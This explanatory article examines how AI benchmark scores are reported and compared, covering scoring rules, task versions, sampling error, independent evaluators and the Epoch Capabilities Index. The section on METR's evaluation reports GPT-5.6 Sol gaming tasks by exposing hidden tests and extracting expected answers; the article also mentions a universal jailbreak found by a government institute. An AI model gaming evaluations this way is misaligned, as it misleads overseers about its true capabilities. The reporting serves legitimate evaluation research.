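*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across an inbox and a bank account. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A grading program then checks an average of 27 points per task, for example whether the right amount is in the right field. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two ways of turning these checks into a score. If sᵢ is the share of credit a model earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then:

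partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A model that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

The benchmark's developers report that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks in full, while OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra. The partial score for the same Opus 4.8 run was 54.8%, so the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two reported scores. The other 18 include any real difference between the models, along with differences in the task set and the settings.

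The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. When models could take several actions per step, Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on full completion, 18.2% to 13.0%, but trailed it slightly on partial credit, 48.9% to 49.5%. The rule affects how much a harness seems to matter as well. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step instead of one raised its full-completion score from 13.9% to 18.2% but left its partial-credit score at about 49%.

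Both rules are reasonable. Full completion is closer to what someone delegating an expense claim wants, and partial credit separates models better while few of them complete any tasks. Among trackers, Epoch AI charts the full-completion score and Steel.dev ranks by the partial-credit score, so the same model can look very weak on one site and fairly competent on the other. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both scores for its larger model, 21.2% for full completion and 53.3% with partial credit.

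### Changes to the tasks

Opus 4.8's scores come from the June release of OSWorld 2.0 and cover all 108 tasks. Astra's score comes from the August release and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 of these. It also gave a zero to a task that had failed during setup, which can lower a model's score by up to 1.2 points when there are so few tasks.

Revising a benchmark can change how models rank. Terminal-Bench tests models on technical work through a computer's command line. According to its results for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost level, at 34.4% and 33.8%. On version 4.0, the same two models scored 37.3% and 44.5%, putting Fable 5 ahead.

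Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight of the 74 tasks for version 4.0, fixed 19 others and gave models eight hours per task, according to the version's notes. They dropped two tasks because the latest models always solved them and two more because models refused them. The removals can't explain most of Fable 5's gain. It had solved the equivalent of about 25 of the old tasks, so even if it had failed all eight that were removed, its score would have risen to only about 38% (25 of 66). The rest of the gain must come from the longer time limit, the repairs, some difference in the setup, or chance.

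The maintainers now number their releases so that users know what to redo. If the first number changes, old results need a fresh run. If the second changes, the grading is different, and users can regrade the old answers. A change in the third leaves the results valid. Version 4.1, for instance, has the same 66 tasks with updated grading. Few benchmarks make it this easy to tell which results still hold, and launch posts often leave out the version.

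### Chance

Two runs with identical settings can still give different scores, and a different choice of questions would have given different scores again. If a model would answer a fraction p of all possible questions of some kind, and a test contains n of them, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 points. For a model that gets half right on a 43-question test, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or about 7.6 points. About one score in three is more than one standard error from the true value, so a single run of the smaller test can't reliably distinguish a 50% model from a 60% one.

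The upward bias of a top score grows in proportion to the standard error. With five equally able models and independent errors, it averages 1.16 standard errors, or about 2.5 points on the 198-question test and nearly 9 points on the 43-question one. One of the models will still rank first, and a launch post can accurately report that lead even though it is due to chance.

OpenAI's launch table lists GPQA Diamond scores for six models, from 92.6% to 96.0%, a spread of 3.4 points. The standard error at that level is about 1.6 points, so the scores of six identical models with independent errors would typically spread over about 4 points. The models all answered the same questions, which makes their errors less independent and the expected spread smaller, but these scores are still weak evidence that any of the six is better at science than the others.

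Because models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores, so the difference between two models is more certain than the margin of error on each score suggests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page gives margins of about 3 points either way, which cover only the variation between runs. As a measure of terminal work in general, a score on 66 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1% as the top three. The gap between first and third is about two tasks.

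### When outsiders rerun a developer's test

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant when measured against the standard error of Epoch's result. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch concludes that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

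The result is good evidence against large errors but weaker evidence against small ones. Epoch's standard errors are between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points to fail the test. The test is probably too lenient, because standard errors of this size reflect the variation expected from the choice of questions, and Epoch and the developers used the same questions. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch substituted one from another evaluator. Of the seven scores developers reported, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Without any bias, at least six of seven would come out higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a slight upward bias, which may exist simply because developers know how to get the best from their own models.

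GPQA is also an easy test to reproduce, since a model only answers multiple-choice questions. Agentic tests leave more room for disagreement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, three sources give scores for the same four models:

| | OpenAI's launch table | Terminal-Bench leaderboard (Snorkel AI) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% | 52.0% |
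| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 53.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 37.3% | 39.9% |

Artificial Analysis scores OpenAI's new model, Astra, slightly higher than OpenAI does, which supports OpenAI's figure. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 varies much more, at 2.1, 0.3 or 7.1 points depending on the source. The harness is a likely reason. The leaderboard runs OpenAI's models in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, whereas Artificial Analysis uses a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, according to a post that the newsletter The Code archived. When Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Astra and Sol in Codex, each scored about 3 points lower than in mini-SWE-agent.

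Sol scores 37.3% in both of the first two columns, and Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have identical scores in both. This suggests that OpenAI's table and the leaderboard share some runs, so Sol's matching scores probably aren't independent confirmation.

In the OSWorld 2.0 results that Steel.dev has collected, developers' partial scores look similar to Snorkel AI's. OpenAI reported 62.6% for Sol and Snorkel got 62.7%. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Opus 5 and Snorkel got 68.3%. Snorkel helped write the benchmark, however, and Steel.dev notes that reproductions by groups with no part in writing it are still rare. Steel.dev also lists Snorkel's run of Opus 5 with 31.4% full completion, while Snorkel's own site shows 44.3% for the same model at the same effort and step limit. A new release of the tasks could explain the difference, but neither site lists the release used.

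These few cases suggest that developers' scores on agentic tests are mostly honest reports of a particular setup. This is consistent with Evaluation Cards, which finds that organizations scoring the same model on the same benchmark disagree about half the time because their setups differ.

Accurate scores don't rule out selective reporting, since Epoch could check only results that somebody had published. A company can truthfully report the result from whichever effort level, run or version of its model scored highest. In 2025, Meta faced accusations that it had published results from an internal version of Llama 4, which it denied. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick nevertheless passed Epoch's check on GPQA.

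### What to check before comparing two scores

A reader needs at least seven details about each score. For the two OSWorld 2.0 results above, they are as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The benchmark's developers | OpenAI |
| Harness | Anthropic's computer-use tool, several actions per step | A "latency simulation", with no further description in the launch post |
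| Effort and limits | Maximum effort, 500 steps | Best result at any effort, no step limit given |
| Attempts | Apparently one run | Not given in the launch post |
| Scoring rule | Full completion | Partial credit |
| Tasks | June release, all 108 | August release, offline subset of 82 |
| Standard error | About 3.9 points | At most about 4.9 points |

The standard errors come from the formula above. With partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because scores between zero and one vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

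Two scores can still be compared when a detail is missing or different, as long as the gap between them is much larger than that detail could plausibly cause. A gap of a few points may be enough on a multiple-choice exam, but on a long game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the harness alone can change the score by more than 35 points.

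## How independent evaluators test models, and what they cannot test

An outside evaluator can choose most of those details itself. If it runs every model with the same harness, limits and scoring rule, its scores can be compared with each other, even when they differ from the developers' own. But the evaluator first needs access to the model, and the developer usually sets the terms of that access.

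### One evaluation from access to publication

METR is a research non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long software tasks on their own. METR (2026) described its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in enough detail for readers to follow it from start to finish.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement.

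METR used its existing tasks and its usual harness, a simple loop called ReAct in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. Some models may perform better with a different harness.

METR detected more cheating in these runs than for any public model it had tested on that harness. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. By that method, it estimated that Sol completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human about 11 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR said neither figure was a robust measurement.

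The evaluator still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That was a sensible fallback, but it means the independent conclusion depended partly on the developer's own results.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR says both sides understood that the review covered only confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

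### What a test costs

Testing a frontier model can be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or about $358,500 in total. For comparison, Epoch AI spent $5 million on all its work in 2025. ARC Prize may have paid less than $358,500, because it calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free usage from developers. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Its text still rules out any run above this limit, even though it mentions the Astra results.

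Most tests are cheaper. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices in April 2026, including these:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 coding problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | A set of general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

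The last two figures are for versions of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

These prices are mostly for a single run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests AI agents on a shared setup, spent about $40,000 to run 9 models through 9 benchmarks once each. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can save money on question-and-answer tests by asking fewer questions. For example, researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agentic tests are harder to shrink. The best method in the same survey reduces their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for question-and-answer tests.

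The time a test takes depends largely on how much hardware the evaluator can rent. PaperBench allows 12 hours per paper, so its 20 papers take half a day on 20 machines or ten days on one. MLE-Bench allows 24 hours per competition, so its 75 competitions take one day on 75 processors or 75 days on one. The evaluator also needs time to check the runs for cheating and broken tasks.

### Epoch's hub and ARC Prize's hidden tasks

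Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub combines Epoch's own runs with results it collects from other sources. For its own runs, Epoch uses the same testing software and documented settings for every model. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond to reduce the effect of chance. Readers can open the full transcripts of most of these runs. Epoch cites the sources of the results it collects but relies on others to have checked the scores.

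A uniform setup can still be unfair to some models. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%, because it didn't put its answers in the required format. Epoch also measured 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. That gap is much larger than any in Epoch's later comparison of eight developers. Epoch attributes it to different settings, but can't tell which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts.

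ARC Prize writes its own benchmarks and does not publish the tasks it uses to test commercial models. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has public tasks for practice, 120 "semi-private" tasks for intermediate leaderboard scores, and another 120 fully private tasks for the final scores in ARC Prize's competition. The leaderboard tasks are only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. It requires every company to agree not to keep them, but admits that some may leak over time.

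ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chance to train on the public ones, so a shrinking gap could mean that the hidden tasks have leaked too. The check works less well when scores are high, since two scores close to 100% can't be far apart.

ARC Prize's rules also require it to publish its results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, and sponsors can't delay or edit them. This matters because AI companies help fund the foundation, including five that it announced as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. The rules make it hard for a company to hide a bad result once ARC Prize has tested its model. But ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and normally requires a commercial service to bring in more than $10 million a month, so it may never test a strong model from a small company.

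### Voting leaderboards and private variants

Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, doesn't need an answer key, and each user brings new questions. Its weakness is that companies can use the same voters to choose which model to release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let a few companies privately test several unreleased variants and publish a rating only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 open models together received less than a third. Companies can train on this data, so a larger share helps them build models whose answers voters prefer. The researchers came from Cohere, a model developer that competes on the leaderboard, and from several universities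 and research institutes.

Some of the benefit of picking the best of several scores is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. Arena's current margin for a new model is about 10 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 5 points.

Arena disputed the findings, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, that companies could submit as many as they liked, and that a released model's rating comes from new votes. If the private votes don't count, the 10 points gained by luck should disappear as new votes come in. But a company that tests many variants still learns from real voters which style of answer wins, an advantage over a developer that tests only one. Choosing the version people prefer is also normal product development, so whether the practice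 is unfair depends on whether readers treat the rating as a measure of popularity or of ability.

Arena tightened its rules in April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, after Meta advertised a rating for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the model it released. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it added the released version to the ranking, where it placed much lower. After the paper came out, Arena rejected the demand to publish ratings for unreleased variants, arguing that the public can't use those models, but it was open to changing how often each model comes up for a vote.

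### Government institutes

Government institutes can test things that private evaluators usually can't. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test in classified settings.

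All of this testing is voluntary. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that all five major US developers take part, but that the center has no permanent legal standing. *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* (Fox Business) reports that Microsoft has made a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

The institutes add less to the public record than their access might suggest. CAISI says it has run 40 evaluations, but that count doesn't show how the models scored. The White House announced in August that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't publish the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

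DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was easier for CAISI to report on. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks, including two held-out ones: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months.

Other parts of government may soon produce more comparable scores. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds.

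Even an institute with good access can measure a model's capabilities and still be unable to verify its final safeguards before launch. The UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In six hours of expert work, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration before launch.

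### FrontierMath as a test of independence

FrontierMath shows that a benchmark can be useful even when its funding raises doubts. Epoch AI published the first version in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding that December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier result. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held out. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions it had access to.

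In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But readers who had doubted the 25% score because of OpenAI's access to the problems had no way to tell these explanations apart.

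OpenAI then commissioned the harder Tier 4, and this time the funding was public. Of its 50 problems, two are public and 20 are held out, which leaves 28 private problems that are not. The obvious check is whether a model does better on those 28 than on the held-out 20. For a model that solves about half of each, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √( 0.25/20 + 0.25/28 ) ≈ 0.146

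That is nearly 15 points, so the model would need to score about 29 points higher on the 28 problems before the difference was clearly more than chance. The held-out problems could therefore reveal wholesale memorization but not a modest advantage.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. Keeping the problems private probably made the errors harder to find, since few outside mathematicians could check them. However, SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, also had serious faults for a long time. Epoch AI now treats the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks in its capability index, so that score changes caused by the corrections aren't counted as progress.

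Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's access matters less for a score that high, because Astra missed only about one problem. Even if all seven of the lost problems had been held-out ones, 13 held-out problems would be left, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them as long as the run included them. The held-out problems had passed through OpenAI's servers whenever someone tested an OpenAI model on them, but Epoch had not shared the solutions.

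### Public and private benchmarks

If developers train on public tests, or on very similar tasks, their models should score better on those tests than on private ones. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks, based mostly on data from Epoch's hub, looked for this difference by comparing open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones.

The method divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually every 5 points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

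The latest open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 fits the range for private benchmarks, and DeepSeek's own claim is closer to the range for public ones, though CAISI's tests included public benchmarks too.

The natural explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, but there are others. The private benchmarks also measure different things, and all three of the benchmarks classed as "reasoning", where the gap is widest, are private. Closed models may also have had an advantage on private benchmarks, since OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems and ARC Prize's semi-private tasks have passed through companies' servers.

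The remaining explanation is that some companies hosting open models run them badly, because of bugs or changes they make, so the scores understate what the models can do. Private benchmarks are more exposed to this problem because their owners have fewer hosts to choose from. An evaluator may not want to send private questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so it rents the model from another company that promises not to keep the data. Evaluators can compare hosts, but small losses in performance are hard to detect.

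An evaluator could test fairly cheaply whether poor hosting lowers an open model's scores by running the model on a public benchmark twice, once through the developer's service and once through the host used for private tests. If the scores matched, poor hosting would be an unlikely explanation for a gap of several months.

The analysis also depends on judgment. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 decided which thresholds had enough data to use. The people running the analysis sometimes overruled it, always to include more thresholds. The difference between results on public and private tests is large enough to take seriously, but the data don't establish how much of it comes from training for the test.

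### Models and questions outsiders can't reach

Epoch says its own evaluation runs exclude models that companies deploy only internally. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations but did not release it to the public, so an independent evaluator could test it only if Anthropic agreed. In April 2026 Transformer relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using the model while CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had no access.

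Even after a model is released, its safeguards can block a test. A model that refuses a question about software flaws scores zero on that question, even if it could have answered correctly. METR and CAISI can sometimes get versions without safeguards, but a university or a small testing company usually gets the same product as any other customer. Scores from that product measure what the public can do with the model, which is useful, but the model may be capable of much more.

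Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize does not send hidden tasks to companies that keep them, so under its rules it cannot test Fable 5 on those tasks unless Anthropic makes an exception.

Evaluators sometimes stop testing new models. HAL, for example, has paused to work on making its results more reliable. The reason is a good one, but the newest models are now missing from its leaderboard, which covers earlier models tested under the same conditions.

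Most evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access and free usage. METR lists 15 evaluations of model capabilities and marks only three as having no company involvement, all of them of Chinese models that anyone can download. The other 12, including every evaluation of a closed model, involved a partnership with the developer.

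Nothing in this record suggests METR softens its findings, and its report on Sol's cheating was unflattering to OpenAI. The greater risk is that a company unhappy with a report may give the evaluator less access next time. Evaluators can avoid some of that dependence by buying access like any other customer, but this costs more, and they have to wait until launch and test the model with its safeguards on.

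## Combining scattered results into one capability index

Evaluators test different models on different benchmarks, so the public record has no score for most combinations of model and benchmark. Ranking models by the average of their available scores can misrank them, because a model that scored 80% on easy tests would place above one that scored 50% on hard tests, even if the second were far more capable.

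The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, combines scattered benchmark results by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its five authors work there, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights.

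### The equation

The method adapts item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 100% for much stronger models and near 0% for much weaker ones.

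The slope determines how fast a benchmark's scores rise with capability around the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's original puzzle test, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

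Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1. The easy one has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one a difficulty of 2. Rearranging the equation gives the capability that a single score implies:

C = D + ln( score / (1 − score) )

Model X scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0 + ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Model Y scores 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 2 + ln(0.27/0.73), or about 1. X ranks above Y even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

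The comparison requires knowing the difficulty of both benchmarks, so some models must have taken both tests. Suppose model Z scores 82% on the easy benchmark and 38% on the hard one. The first score puts Z's capability at 1.5. The second puts Z half a unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 2. Relying on one model to link the benchmarks is risky, though. If Z were unusually good at the hard benchmark in particular and scored 50%, the same calculation would put the difficulty at 1.5 and lower Y's estimated capability by half a unit.

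Without linking models, no comparison is possible. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, adds many internal benchmarks that have few links to the public ones, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Fitting it to real scores

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under 20% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program isn't given release dates or computing budgets, so the method doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

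Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit on the paper's scale equal to about 24 ECI points. Therefore, only differences between models' ECI scores are informative.

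Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's range. Scores near the extremes are less informative because a small error in the score produces a large error in the implied capability. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 52% raises the implied capability by 0.08, while going from 97% to 99% raises it by 1.1. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

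Epoch has also changed how it calculates uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how far they could move one estimate before the overall fit became 5% worse. The current index uses Bayesian statistics, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch publishes the average for each model and a 90% credible interval, meaning a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the equation is right. The program also learns how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, then:

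standard deviation = 2s√( μ(1 − μ) )

At an expected score of 90%, for example, the noise is 60% as large as at 50%.

Some of the intervals are wide. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the recent pace, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well inside it. The interval for Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so the index gives only a very rough estimate of that model's capability. Intervals tend to widen with distance from the two anchor models, which have no uncertainty by definition. A shortage of benchmarks hard enough for the newest models probably widens them further.

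### Scores missing by choice

The intervals cover noise in the scores that Epoch has. They don't cover the possibility that a developer withheld a bad one.

Suppose X's developer also ran the hard benchmark, got 30% and didn't publish the result. That score alone implies a capability of 2 + ln(0.30/0.70), or about 1.15. Averaging the two estimates lowers X's capability from 2.0 to about 1.6 and cuts its lead over Y from 1.0 to 0.6. A least-squares fit to both scores would lower X's capability further, to about 1.4, because a score nearer the middle of the curve has more influence on the fit than one near the top.

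Most missing scores don't cause this problem. Evaluators may run an expensive mathematics test only on strong models, which the equation can handle because it already predicts that weak models would do badly. Scores missing because of a tight budget are also harmless on average. Bias appears when the score itself affects whether anyone publishes it, so that the published results are better than the model's capability would predict. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

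A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. Suppose each test gives the model's true capability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points (about 10 percentage points near the middle of WeirdML's scale). If a developer runs four tests and hides the worst result, the model's estimated capability will be about 1.7 points too high on average, or about six weeks of frontier progress. Publishing the best four of eight results instead raises it by about 3.6 points, or about three months.

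Selective reporting also affects other companies' models. If developers publish only their good results on a hard benchmark, the fit makes the benchmark look easier than it is. Suppose its estimated difficulty is 1.7 instead of 2. Then the estimated capability of Y, whose developer honestly reported 27%, drops from 1.0 to 0.7.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores. Epoch therefore runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they flatter the model. This is a good defence, particularly for recent models, because Epoch uses developers' scores mainly for older benchmarks. Today's frontier models score so high on most of those benchmarks that the results don't matter much.

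The defence has limits. A developer can avoid a bad result by not submitting its model to a leaderboard or by not giving Epoch access to it. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Epoch also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across its effort settings. The best of several scores tends to be too high, so a model tested at many settings has a small advantage over one tested once.

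The best correction is for an outsider to run the missing test. When that isn't possible, an analyst can refit the index without developer-reported scores and see which models fall. This can expose some selective reporting, but it removes links between benchmarks and leaves some models with too few scores.

Another option is to calculate how low the missing score would have to be to change the conclusion. With simple averaging, X would tie with Y only if its missing score were about 12%. If models that match X on other tests usually score at least 30% on the hard benchmark, X is probably still ahead.

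A more ambitious correction adds a second equation for how likely a developer is to publish a result, given how good the result is. The data contain no unpublished scores to check this equation against, so the corrected index depends heavily on what the analyst assumes. Trying several assumptions and reporting the range would be more honest than publishing one corrected number.

### How well one number predicts scores

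Ho and colleagues compared their equation's predictions with the actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect predictions and 0 would mean doing no better than always guessing the benchmark's average. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. These results are encouraging, but they overstate the equation's predictive accuracy because it was fitted to the same scores. A check against outside data is more convincing. The paper's capability estimates predict METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

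The prediction errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on coding. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things. They also cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data and called it "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

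The main objection to the index is that one number hides uneven abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests this by giving each model four ability scores instead of one, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The results support the objection, because the four-score version predicted results left out of the fit much better than the one-number version, by about 1,000 points on the paper's measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 33.

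That advantage probably overstates the problem with the ECI, because the analysis includes human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much four abilities would help with data from AI models alone, which is what the ECI uses.

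The four-ability version also needs more information than the record contains. Only 6% of the cells in its table have scores, and the program must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. One of the assumptions that fixed this is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. This is reasonable, but it builds some progress into an index that people might use to measure progress.

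Epoch AI replies to the objection by comparing the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a general ability useful across many tasks. It accepts that a specialized model may score low on the ECI despite being very good in its field. A January 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that benchmark scores are well correlated even across domains, which offers some support for a general ability.

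Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the general index's scale. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Each of these indexes requires a minimum of only two benchmarks in its domain, so they are based on less evidence than the general one.

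Epoch's reply holds for questions about the overall pace of progress. It is less useful to a buyer who needs a coding model or a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because one ability can improve sharply while the general index barely changes. Uneven abilities also make selective reporting more effective, since the maker of a strong coding model can hide a real weakness in vision by leaving out those scores. If every benchmark measured the same ability, leaving out low scores would hide only chance variation.

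### How the values change between editions

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change even when nobody has tested it again. New results for other models can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark used to test it, and new benchmarks can change the links between results.

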